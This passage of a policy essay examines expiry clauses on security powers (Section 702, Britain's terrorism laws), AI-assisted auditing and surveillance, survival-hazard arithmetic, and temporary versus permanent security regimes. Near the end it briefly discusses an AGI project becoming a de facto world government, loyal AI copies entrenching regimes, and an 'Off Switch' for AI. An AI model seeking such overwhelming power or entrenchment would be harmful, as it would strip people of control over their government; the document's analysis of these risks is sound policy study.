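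An expiry clause requires a power's supporters, rather than its critics, to win the vote. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each independently have an 80 per cent chance of supporting a power. If the power is permanent, repeal requires all three to oppose it, which has a 0.8 per cent chance (ignoring veto overrides). If it is about to expire, renewal requires all three to support it, which has a 51 per cent chance. Real legislatures renew security powers much more often than that because the fear of blame affects all three at once.

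### Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets American agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write the rules for choosing targets and searching the data. A special court approves the rules for up to a year, but does not approve each target. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the director's office estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024.

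The agencies are not allowed to target Americans, but they collect an American's messages whenever she writes to a target. The FBI can then search the stored messages for her name without a warrant, and these searches have caused most of the controversy. In an opinion published in 2023, the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper searches, as Locke Step recounts. FBI staff had looked up people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says they also looked up members of Congress and journalists.

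| Date | What Congress did | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Passed the law | Put parts of a secret programme on a legal footing |
| December 2012 | Renewed it for five years | None |
| January 2018 | Renewed it for almost six years | Court order needed before the FBI read results in some criminal cases |
| December 2023 | Extended it for four months in the defence bill | None |
| April 2024 | Renewed it for two years | Stricter approval and audits of FBI searches; drug trafficking added as a purpose |
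| April 2026 | Extended it twice, to 12 June | None |
| June 2026 | Let it expire | Collection continued under existing court approval |

The 2024 renewal of Section 702 restrained the FBI. The bureau searched for Americans 119,383 times in 2022, 57,094 times in 2023, 5,518 times in 2024 and 7,413 times in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Some of the fall came before the new law, while the FBI was changing its own rules. The law also widened the programme by allowing collection on the drug trade, and a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

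The most favourable account of these reforms comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a watchdog whose members can read classified files. In the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), PCLOB's staff found that 98.5 per cent of the FBI's searches for Americans between April and November 2024 followed the rules. Officials now review each search once beforehand and twice afterwards. Searches concerning politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, though such searches can be proper, for example to warn a politician that foreign spies are targeting him. The staff also worried that the FBI might now be searching too little, partly because its employees feared that a mistake would hurt their careers. That suggests accountability had changed their behaviour, even if it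 also discouraged some useful searches.

There are reasons to be careful with the 98.5 per cent figure. The privacy group EPIC (2026) cites Senator Ron Wyden's statement about "major compliance problems" with the programme, and the court's latest approval, from March 2026, is still secret. In 2023 the oversight board had five members, and a majority of three recommended that a court should approve the FBI's access to Americans' messages. President Trump removed those three, all Democrats, in early 2025. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that one Republican remained on a board that needs three members for a quorum, so the 2026 findings are the staff's and were not voted on by a full board.

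A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful. He wrote that unlimited power to dismiss members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended his ruling that July. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the case was on hold in April 2026, pending a Supreme Court decision in another dispute about presidential dismissals. An oversight board offers weak protection if the government it oversees can remove members who disagree, though the staff's account of the FBI may be accurate.

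Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 for reasons only partly to do with privacy. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* records that the House voted 235 to 191 in April to renew it until 2029, but the Senate refused in June, by 52 votes to 47, to take up the bill. Trump had meanwhile chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known experience of national security, as acting intelligence director. Democrats then refused to support even a short extension, which failed in the House by 198 votes to 218, with 19 Republicans also voting against it.

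Collection of foreign communications hardly changed after the law lapsed. Congress had allowed existing court approvals to outlast the law, and the current one runs until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. According to Banner and Backbone, Jay Clayton, who became intelligence director after the lapse, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected.

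In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) describes senior Democrats on the intelligence committees pressing to renew the surveillance law before newly elected members arrive. Some senators want to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which would leave no separate vote on warrants. As of early December 2026, Congress had not renewed the law.

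So far the expiry date has worked better as a source of bargaining power than as a way to end surveillance. The nine-month grace period may even have helped the critics, since legislators who vote to end surveillance immediately risk blame for the next attack. Glenn Gerstell, a former chief lawyer of the National Security Agency (NSA), conceded in KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", but he still thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could have eliminated.

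### Britain's temporary law

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law eight days later, after less than two days in Parliament. It banned the Irish Republican Army and let the police arrest suspected terrorists without a warrant and hold them for 48 hours, a period the home secretary could extend by five days. He could also exclude people from Great Britain, including British citizens from Northern Ireland. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who introduced these powers, called them draconian. The Act was to expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it.

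Parliament kept renewing the Prevention of Terrorism Act, and passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The 1984 version extended the powers of arrest to international terrorism. At most renewals, MPs could accept or reject the whole package but not amend it, so a member who disliked one power could vote against it only by rejecting them all. If each of about 25 renewals had independently had a 90 per cent chance of passing, the chance of all of them passing would have been only 7 per cent, so the government's chance of winning each vote was evidently much higher.

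By the early 1990s, police in Great Britain had detained about 7,000 people under the successive Acts and released more than four-fifths of them without charge. The sociologist Paddy Hillyard, who interviewed some of them for *Suspect Community* (1993), argued that the law had made Irish people in general into suspects. Police may have had reasonable grounds to suspect some of the people they released, but the burden fell heavily on a minority, as one would expect from Waldron's argument about liberty and security.

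Independent reviewers and the courts had limited success in restricting the law. In 1983 one reviewer, Lord Jellicoe, recommended removing the words "Temporary Provisions" from the title because they no longer described the law. In 1987 another, Lord Colville, recommended abolishing the exclusion orders, but the government kept them for another eleven years. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Brogan* that Britain had broken the European Convention by holding a man for four days and six hours without bringing him before a judge. The government formally exempted itself from that part of the Convention and continued the practice.

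Two years after the Good Friday Agreement largely ended the conflict that had prompted the temporary law, the Terrorism Act 2000 replaced it with a permanent one. The new Act covered terrorism for any political, religious or ideological cause. It was milder in some ways, because a judge now had to approve longer detention and there were no exclusion orders. The government had let the power to make those orders lapse in 1998, so the renewal procedure did eventually remove one of the harshest powers.

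### Powers that ended

A later British expiry date worked as intended. In 2006 Parliament allowed the police to hold terrorism suspects for 28 days before charging them. The limit would return to 14 days unless Parliament renewed the longer period each year. By January 2011 the police had not held anyone for more than 14 days since 2007, and the government let the power lapse. The 14-day limit was still twice the 1974 limit.

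The clearest American case is the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The oversight board, which then had all its members, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015, after a short lapse, Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower system. The NSA abandoned that system by 2019, and the legal provision behind it expired in March 2020. Congress has not restored the provision, though an older, narrower power to demand certain business records remains.

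Agencies can also give up part of a power. The NSA used to collect messages that mentioned a Section 702 target, even if the target had neither sent nor received them. It stopped in 2017 after breaking the surveillance court's rules, and Congress banned the practice in 2024. PCLOB reports that the NSA has not resumed it.

In each of these cases, somebody could show that the power was doing little good or that officials were breaking the rules. The expiry date then made it easier for opponents to act on the evidence. The evidence about the phone records programme reached the public because an employee broke the law, although judges and a few legislators had known about the programme for years.

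In the late 1970s many American states passed "sunset" laws that would close public agencies unless legislators renewed them. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey found that 36 states had passed such laws and about a third of those states had repealed or suspended them. Regular reviews take a lot of legislators' time, and legislators have less time for each one when many powers expire together.

Emergency powers have a worse record. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Emergency powers may not be the cause, since governments often declare emergencies when their democracies are already in trouble. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt partly avoid this problem in *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022) by studying natural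 disasters, which governments don't choose. They found that human rights suffered more where the constitution made it easier to declare an emergency. More people also died in disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages, so the extra power did not seem to make people safer.

### What AI changes

AI could make oversight much more thorough. For example, if an agency runs 3 million searches a year and 5 per cent are improper, human auditors who check one search in a hundred would see 1,500 of the 150,000 improper ones. An AI that checked all 3 million, catching 90 per cent of the improper searches and wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the rest, would catch 135,000 and raise 57,000 false alarms. About 18 full-time staff could review all 192,000 flags at ten minutes each. The chance of detecting a single improper search on a political opponent would rise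 from 1 to 90 per cent, provided the log contained evidence that the search was improper.

That last condition is hard to meet. An official can write a false reason beside a search, and an auditor cannot examine a search that nobody logged. PCLOB mentions privacy risks from a "filter function" in an FBI system. The function reportedly let staff pick out particular people's messages without the system counting it as a search. An AI auditor would need access to the underlying computer systems as well as the log.

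Governments already use AI to check some of their own work. Brazil's federal audit court has used a program called Alice since 2017 to read new public tenders and alert auditors to suspicious ones. Several American police forces have used software from the company Truleo to analyse body camera recordings, most of which supervisors would never have time to watch. Seattle's police dropped the software after the officers' union objected. In 2025 the Scottish government used a British government tool, Consult, to sort more than 2,000 replies to a public consultation into themes. Legislators would need a similar summary of surveillance records.

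None of these systems audits secret surveillance. Justice Department lawyers do audit every FBI search for an American under Section 702, but they can manage this because there are now only about 7,400 a year. One proposal, along the lines of Forethought's designs for confidential auditing, is to let an independent AI inspect an intelligence agency's systems and brief legislators on the results, but nobody appears to have tried it yet. If such an AI had been reporting to the oversight board, it would have had few people left to brief after the board lost most of its members in January 2025.

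AI surveillance is further along, partly because agencies want it. British police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with live facial recognition in 2024. Labour costs used to limit this sort of monitoring. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that following a suspect by car cost $275 an hour, compared with 36 cents an hour for a GPS tracker left in place for a month. After the Supreme Court restricted such trackers in 2012, the FBI's chief lawyer said the bureau had switched off about 3,000 of them, and few police forces could have afforded that many teams of drivers.

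Interpreting what people say and do used to take an enormous staff, but AI is now making it much cheaper. The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16 million East Germans, and the same ratio in the United States would mean about 1.9 million. Replacing such employees with software removes a political limit as well as a financial one, because employees can refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists. Snowden, for example, disclosed the phone-records programme, which might have continued for many more years if software had done his job.

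### Why a greater danger could weaken these safeguards

Under moderate threats, Britain and the United States kept holding elections that governments could lose, and their courts and legislatures slowly corrected some abuses. Most of the security powers lasted much longer than the public was first told they would, and several expanded. This is some evidence that emergency powers don't quickly destroy established democracies, but it gives little reason to expect temporary powers to end on time.

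A threat to civilization would make it harder to let a power lapse. Suppose a nine-month lapse creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that the power would have prevented. The expected loss is 0.3 lives if the attack would kill 3,000 people, and 120,000 lives if it would kill 1.2 billion. Few legislators would accept the larger loss to win a warrant requirement. Gerstell's argument that Congress should not accept an avoidable risk is debatable for Section 702, but it would be very hard to rebut if one pathogen could kill billions.

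Reviewers would also lose their best evidence. The oversight board could check whether phone records had helped in actual investigations because there had been many of them. If nobody has ever tried to release a civilization-destroying pathogen, reviewers could not tell whether a security power had deterred every attacker or done nothing.

Powers introduced in response to severe danger are sometimes withdrawn. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for conscription, security and rationing. Thirty-nine government bodies were using the records by 1950. That December, a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. He lost in court, but the judges criticized the police for routinely demanding cards, and the government abolished them in 1952. The war had clearly ended by then, whereas the danger from knowledge of how to make an easy weapon would have no clear end.

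The surveillance Bostrom describes would also cover the people who are supposed to oversee it. A government that monitored everyone would hold recordings of the legislators voting on renewal, the judges hearing complaints and the journalists investigating abuses. The FBI searched data collected under Section 702 for information about members of Congress, even though the programme could not legally target any American.

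Expiry dates are more credible when a society has other protection. If buildings already had clean air and every household had a good mask, legislators could let a monitoring law lapse for a few months without risking civilization. If monitoring were the only defence, they would probably renew the law every time it expired, whatever auditors had found.

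## Permanent and temporary security regimes and long-run risk

Legislators can end a security power more easily when people have other protection, but that protection might take decades or centuries to develop. Over that time, the small yearly risk of an attack adds up, and so does the small yearly risk that the regime meant to prevent attacks becomes a tyranny nobody can remove. A regime's duration can therefore matter as much as its effectiveness.

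### How yearly risks add up

The hazard rate is the chance per year of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If it is 1 per cent, the chance of getting through 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. When the rate changes from year to year, adding up all the yearly rates gives the total hazard, H, and the chance of survival is

survival = e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), which applies the method to the risk of falls, derives the formula by cutting time into tiny intervals and multiplying together the chances of surviving each one. A total hazard of 0.1 gives a 90 per cent chance of survival, a total of 1 gives 37 per cent and a total of 5 gives less than 1 per cent.

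If the yearly hazard never changes, the average time until catastrophe is one divided by that hazard. At 0.5 per cent a year, the average is 200 years. Cutting the hazard fivefold, to 0.1 per cent, raises it to 1,000 years. The extra 800 years would matter a great deal to the people who lived in them, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years would still be only about 1 in 22,000. Under any constant hazard, the chance of survival approaches zero over time. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, points out that with a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving a million years is about 10^−43.

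Civilization has a chance of never suffering a catastrophe only if the yearly hazard falls fast enough for its sum over all time to be finite. Statisticians call the share of a population that never suffers an event the "cure fraction" (*Is there a cap on longevity?*, 2021). Suppose that the hazard starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every 50 years. The sum is then about 0.72, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is 49 per cent. Now suppose that the hazard after t years is 1/(100 + t), so that it also starts at 1 per cent but takes 100 years to halve and 900 years to fall to a tenth. The chance of having avoided catastrophe is 10 per cent after 900 years and 1 per cent after 9,900, and it keeps shrinking towards zero even though each year is safer than the one before.

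*Survival Strategies* (2008) converts a falling hazard into an equivalent number of years at a constant one. If each year's hazard is a fixed fraction b of the previous year's, the total risk over an infinite future is the same as the risk over 1/(1 − b) years at the starting rate. If the hazard falls by 2 per cent a year, that is 50 years, so a civilization that started at 0.5 per cent a year would have a 78 per cent chance of surviving forever.

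### The time of perils

Some philosophers hope that the hazard will fall in this way. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes the time of perils, a term from the astronomer Carl Sagan, as the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, outcomes more severe than Bostrom's devastation. Toby Ord, who develops the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), estimates the risk over the next century at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level each century, humanity would have a 16 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. Like Sagan, Ord attributes the danger more to a lack of wisdom than to an excess of technology, so he expects it to pass as humanity matures.

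The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that the enormous value many people place on reducing existential risk depends on such a fall in risk. Suppose that every century is equally valuable and carries a 20 per cent chance of extinction. People who survive this century can expect an average of five centuries, including this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, so it is worth 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If the risk were 1 per cent, survivors could expect 100 centuries, but cutting it by a tenth would add only 0.1 points, so the gain would again be a tenth of a century. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut adds more to the chance of survival, but survivors can expect a shorter future, and in this simple model the two effects cancel exactly.

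The value of the same cut depends on how soon the danger passes. If the risk stays at 20 per cent for two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent, the cut is worth 16 centuries. But if the danger lasts for 20 centuries, the cut is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity will probably not survive until the safe period. Even cutting a 20 per cent risk by 90 per cent in every future century is worth only 45 centuries. Thorstad accepts that even the smaller gains may be well worth having, and denies only that they are astronomically large.

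Thorstad then asks why anyone should expect risk to fall, and finds the appeal to wisdom "thin on details". Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad replies that a country with a twentieth of the world's people already has a reason to prevent a twentieth of the harm, so uniting the world would make prevention at most twenty times as important to the decision-maker. Institutions such as citizens' assemblies for future generations can make politics more patient, but he suspects voters would reject a government much more patient than they are.

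This objection applies to collective reasoning. Even if uniting the world cut an annual hazard of 0.5 per cent twentyfold, to 0.025 per cent, the chance of survival would be 78 per cent over 1,000 years and 8 per cent over 10,000. Gradually making better decisions is therefore unlikely to produce lasting safety by itself. But better reasoning could also help people find and install a particular defence that would keep working even if their descendants were no wiser.

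In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) suggest a different reason to expect the hazard to fall. As people grow richer, they give up more consumption for safety, because another dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The hazard could then rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich, even if new technology would always make the world more dangerous without policy. Thorstad criticized an earlier draft for treating consumption, rather than technology, as the source of danger. In the 2024 version the hazard depends on both technology and policy, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his criticism. He also objected that real governments underfund protection that benefits everyone. This objection still applies because the main result assumes that policy is close to optimal.

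Their model also shows why stopping all technological progress would not be safe. If people stay forever at a level of technology with any hazard above zero, catastrophe is certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a world thrown back to 1924, which might be safer at first, but its people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If this happened often enough, one of the standoffs would end badly. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, but it can backfire if safety improves on its own schedule. In one of their examples, policies and tools cut the hazard at a fixed pace regardless of technology. The total hazard is then finite if technology grows slowly but infinite if it grows fast. Faster invention could therefore remove the chance of lasting survival if institutions improve at a fixed speed.

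Thorstad has since conceded in an online discussion that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils would, on many assumptions, restore the astronomical value of reducing risk. Such a small chance may be enough for people deciding whether to work on prevention. It is much less useful to a government choosing a security regime, which needs to know whether the danger is likely to end and roughly when.

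### Five cases over a thousand years

An example with invented hazards shows how much this matters. In it, "survival" means avoiding both devastation and lock-in, and every loss is final, although in reality people might rebuild after an attack.

| Case | Yearly hazard | Total over 1,000 years | Survival over 1,000 years | Survival over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.5 per cent | 5 | 0.7 per cent | Practically zero |
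| Better reasoning | 0.1 per cent | 1 | 37 per cent | 0.005 per cent |
| Permanent security regime | 0.01 per cent from attack and 0.05 per cent from lock-in | 0.6 | 55 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| The same regime for 100 years, after which the vulnerability ends | 0.06 per cent, then 0.001 per cent | 0.069 | 93 per cent | 85 per cent |
| Better reasoning for 100 years, after which the vulnerability ends | 0.1 per cent, then 0.001 per cent | 0.109 | 90 per cent | 82 per cent |

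Under the temporary regime, 100 years at 0.06 per cent a year add 0.06 to the total, and the remaining 900 years at 0.001 per cent a year add 0.009.

The attack hazards are at least plausible. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* draws on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters gave a 9 per cent chance, and experts a 20 per cent chance, of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, those are hazards of about 0.12 and 0.29 per cent a year. They cover every cause, including wars between states, so the hazard from easily made weapons alone should be lower today, though it could rise sharply after a dangerous discovery. The lock-in hazard is harder to check. It is ten times the average rate implied by Caplan's guess about world totalitarianism, and that guess was not an estimate for a world under permanent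 surveillance.

In these cases, ending the vulnerability matters much more than the choice between a security regime and better reasoning. Ending it after a century raises the chance of survival from 55 to 93 per cent under the regime and from 37 to 90 per cent under better reasoning, leaving a difference of only about four percentage points between them. A permanent regime that stops nine-tenths of the attacks that better reasoning would miss does much worse than a century of better reasoning that ends with the vulnerability removed.

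### Which inputs would reverse the result

The two routes give similar chances of survival only because better reasoning keeps the hazard down to 0.1 per cent a year during the dangerous century. If the hazard stayed at 0.5 per cent, survival would be 60 per cent, compared with 93 per cent under the regime. With a weapon as simple as the one in "easy nukes", the hazard might be 5 per cent a year. Survival without the regime would then be less than 1 per cent, and a solution due in a hundred years would almost certainly come too late. The choice of route matters much more in this situation, which is the one that worries Bostrom.

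Other changes to the example favour better reasoning. Surveillance might slow the research that would end the danger, as Deutsch's and Tabarrok's arguments suggest. If the solution took 168 years under the regime instead of 100, the regime would lose its advantage. The same would happen if the supposedly temporary regime had about a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanent. The example also treats lock-in and devastation as equally bad. If lock-in is more than about 1.8 times as bad, the century of better reasoning is preferable even when the regime ends on time.

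Ending the regime can be a mistake too. Suppose that officials dismantle it after 100 years because they wrongly believe the vulnerability has ended, and the hazard returns to 0.1 per cent a year. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then 38 per cent, compared with 55 per cent under a permanent regime. On these figures, ending the regime improves the chance of survival only if the hazard without it is below 0.06 per cent a year.

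All five cases also assume that the vulnerability exists, but nobody knows whether it does. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point about superintelligent AI, which it treats as closer to a single trial than to a risk that recurs every year. Either the dangerous technology is impossible, or people have to survive its arrival once. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that no easy weapon exists and a 50 per cent chance of a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then slightly above 50 per cent, whereas a constant hazard of 0.25 per cent a year, the average of the two, would give only 8 per cent. People who think there is probably no easy weapon have little reason to want a permanent regime, because if they are right, it would add a lock-in hazard without providing any protection.

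### What could end a vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes stabilizing the world against a vulnerability from closing it. A security regime stabilizes the world by stopping people from using the weapon, and the danger returns if the regime fails. A vulnerability closes when an affordable defence arrives, or when technology regresses so far that nobody can make the weapon. Bostrom adds that regression may not be enough, because existing weapons could outlast the factories that made them.

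The most attractive way to close a vulnerability is a defence that works no matter who attacks, such as cleaning the air in buildings. It still needs upkeep, though less than a police system does. If a building's owner stops replacing the air filters, the building becomes vulnerable again.

People could also close a vulnerability by changing who is able to act, though such protection may not last. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, governments reduced the known stocks of the virus to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, which left very few people able to obtain it. Then in 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had assembled horsepox, a related virus, from commercially made DNA, which meant that controlling the stocks no longer guaranteed control of smallpox.

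Some people hope that spreading to other planets will make humanity safer, since one disaster could no longer reach everyone. *Survival Strategies* considers the same problem for copies of stored data and finds that adding one independent copy per period is enough for lasting survival. Suppose that each settled world has an independent 20 per cent chance of destruction per century, that people add one world each century, and that survivors resettle any that are lost. The chance of losing every world is 20 per cent in the first century, 4 per cent in the second and 0.8 per cent in the third. The chance that humanity survives forever is about 76 per cent.

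The calculation depends on each world's risk being independent. If there were also a 1 per cent chance per century of a disaster that reached every world, humanity would have at most a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 centuries, however many worlds it settled. Thorstad accepts that settlements would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that Martian colonists could hold out against a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth, and he thinks people who had killed everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably send it to Mars. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but he doesn't expect them to exist for millennia.

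Dispersal helps even less against devastation as Bostrom defines it. If an attacker could kill everybody on one planet, people would have to be spread evenly across at least seven planets to keep the loss below 15 per cent of humanity. A small colony on Mars might prevent extinction while leaving almost everyone as exposed as before.

Closing one vulnerability leaves any others open. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers civilizations that face several independent threats and have to survive all of them. If people know nothing about the threats and treat every survival rate as equally likely, the average chance of surviving each one is a half, and the chance of surviving three is one in eight. A government should therefore be slow to assume that life after its security regime will be safe just because it has dealt with the weapon that led to the regime.

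If no defence is possible, the vulnerability may be permanent, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons might be such a case. In the example, people in a permanently vulnerable world would have to choose between better reasoning, which would give them a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years, and a permanent security regime, which would give them a 55 per cent chance.

Neither is good enough for the long run, but the regime's hazard doesn't have to stay constant. If its inhabitants could halve the combined hazard of attack and lock-in every century, starting from 0.06 per cent a year, the total hazard over all time would be about 0.087 and they would have a 92 per cent chance of lasting safety. They would need better collective reasoning to do this, because they would have to keep improving the regime's accuracy and its protections against abuse, and could never expect to do without the regime.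 Thorstad's doubts about growing wisdom apply fully to this hope.

### Permanent, temporary and standby regimes

A permanent regime that made people safer from attack could easily become more dangerous in other ways over time. Bostrom writes that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the new rulers might never let anyone try an alternative.

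AI could make such a capture last much longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators can't be sure their human supporters will stay loyal, but a regime could store a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries partly because people can copy a text unchanged, and AI might let people copy a whole regime. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues more broadly that states serve human needs largely because they depend on human participation, and that AI could weaken this dependence.

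The constant lock-in hazard of 0.05 per cent a year may therefore be too low. At that rate, a regime has a 78 per cent chance of going 500 years without lock-in. If the hazard doubled every century as machines took over from officials, the chance would be about 21 per cent.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests that advanced AI could let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely. A government might make its promise to end a temporary regime believable by having AI systems shut the regime down on a fixed date, whatever the rulers at that time wanted. But the same technology could enforce a permanent regime just as firmly, and a badly written shutdown rule would be very hard to correct.

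The most developed recent proposal for a temporary world government concerns AI rather than weapons. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence improved it so quickly that the project gained an overwhelming advantage over every state. Such a project might become a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one. MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer a coalition of democratic governments to run it under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to negotiate a new structure after a set number of years. They think people will be much better at designing a world government once they have had more time to think and have more capable AI to help them. They say they hold these conclusions weakly.

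Forethought also proposes giving each country a fixed number of votes, with more for larger countries. If votes changed with population, a country could seize control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But fixed votes could become badly out of proportion over time, which is another reason to renegotiate them.

The model is Intelsat, the organization that built the first global system of communications satellites. Governments founded it in 1964 under interim agreements that aimed at a permanent arrangement by 1970. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the United States accepted a limit of 40 per cent of the votes, down from about 61 per cent at the start. The precedent is encouraging because a dominant country gave up some control after agreeing to renegotiate. But the renegotiation finished three years late, and the stakes were far lower. The American government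 could not have used its satellites to disarm the other members, whereas a project with an overwhelming military advantage could refuse to renegotiate.

A binding promise therefore does little unless somebody other than the project's leader can enforce it. Forethought wants several governments to have real control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. *How to make the future better* adds more specific precautions, such as restricting the use of AI to assist coups and buying military AI from several suppliers. Both would have to be in place before the interim government became strong enough to refuse them.

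How much a temporary regime achieves depends on what people do with the time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this for a pause in AI development. It separates the hazard of keeping AI at a given level from the hazard of jumping quickly to a higher one. A pause stops the jumps, but the hazard from existing systems continues until safety research reduces it. In the main example, unrestrained development has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a year of safety research cuts the later hazard to 36 per cent of what it would have been. If people did that research before any danger began, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 39 per cent. These figures are assumptions, but the use of the time matters for weapons too. If nobody built air filters or improved vaccines during a century of surveillance, the vulnerability would remain when the surveillance ended.

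Barnett and Scher, whose main concern is loss of control over AI, propose that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments could later use it to impose a worldwide halt, which would last until researchers had "justified confidence" that work could resume without catastrophic risk. That might take decades. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of a bad lock-in as medium under this plan and high if the United States raced to establish unilateral control over AI. They also concede that a halt is not a complete strategy, since people would still have to work out how to end it safely.

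A surveillance Panopticon built early and kept mostly switched off would be a much more intrusive standby measure. Bostrom points out that just having the capacity would take civilization out of one part of the semi-anarchic condition. It would also let any future ruler impose totalitarian control by switching the system on, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

Suppose that a standby system has a lock-in hazard of 0.02 per cent a year, and that governments switch it on in time to stop half of the attacks that better reasoning would have missed, which leaves an attack hazard of 0.05 per cent a year. If the vulnerability ends after 100 years and officials then dismantle the system, survival over 1,000 years is 92 per cent, almost as high as under the active regime. If they only switch it off, the lock-in hazard continues for another 900 years and survival falls to 77 per cent.

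A standby system also depends more on foresight than a permanent one does, because somebody has to notice the danger before the first attack. If nobody recognizes what the blogger in Bostrom's story has published until a pathogen is spreading, the cameras will have been off when they were needed. Standby defences such as a warehouse full of masks avoid most of this trade-off, because they can also sit unused for years but nobody could use them to establish a dictatorship.

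### Deciding when a regime should end

Officials who promise to end a security regime "when the danger has passed" can decide that it never has. The history of expiry clauses suggests that an end date alone is not enough either, since legislators tend to renew powers they are afraid to lose. A better rule would specify in advance when the regime ends, using conditions that outsiders could test.

They couldn't test the hazard directly. To be 95 per cent confident that the hazard was below 0.001 per cent a year, people would have to wait about 300,000 years without a catastrophe. But they could test each part of a defence. If examiners run 300 independent tests of a system and find no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. For a regime against engineered pathogens, the conditions might look like this:

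| Condition for ending the regime | How to check it | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clean air in most shared buildings | Release harmless particles in randomly chosen buildings and measure how fast the filters remove them | Engineers from several countries |
| Quick protection against a new pathogen | Hold unannounced exercises, from the first genetic sequence to the delivery of masks and vaccines | Public health bodies that do not run the programme |
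| No easy source of dangerous DNA | Send disguised test orders to a random sample of suppliers, and try to defeat the controls in synthesis machines | Biosecurity specialists working under licence |
| No obvious way around the defences | Pay independent teams to look for one in secret | A security-cleared panel that includes critics of the regime |
| No surviving means of mass surveillance | Inspect data centres, confirm that the archives are gone and remove the cameras | Courts, opposition parties and foreign inspectors |

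The thresholds would be hard to choose. The regime would never end if governments demanded perfect performance, but thresholds set too low would let it end while a single release could still kill billions. The fourth condition is the weakest, because a team might fail to find a way around the defences even if one exists. Testing it also creates an information hazard, since a successful team would have invented a new attack.

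The agency that runs the regime should supply evidence but shouldn't decide whether to end it, because its staff would lose their jobs and some of their power if it ended. Defence manufacturers have the opposite interest, since a finding that their products work would help sell them. A panel with members from several countries, including some nominated by the regime's opponents, would be harder for either to control. Its members would need access to the secret evidence and protection from dismissal by the government they were judging.

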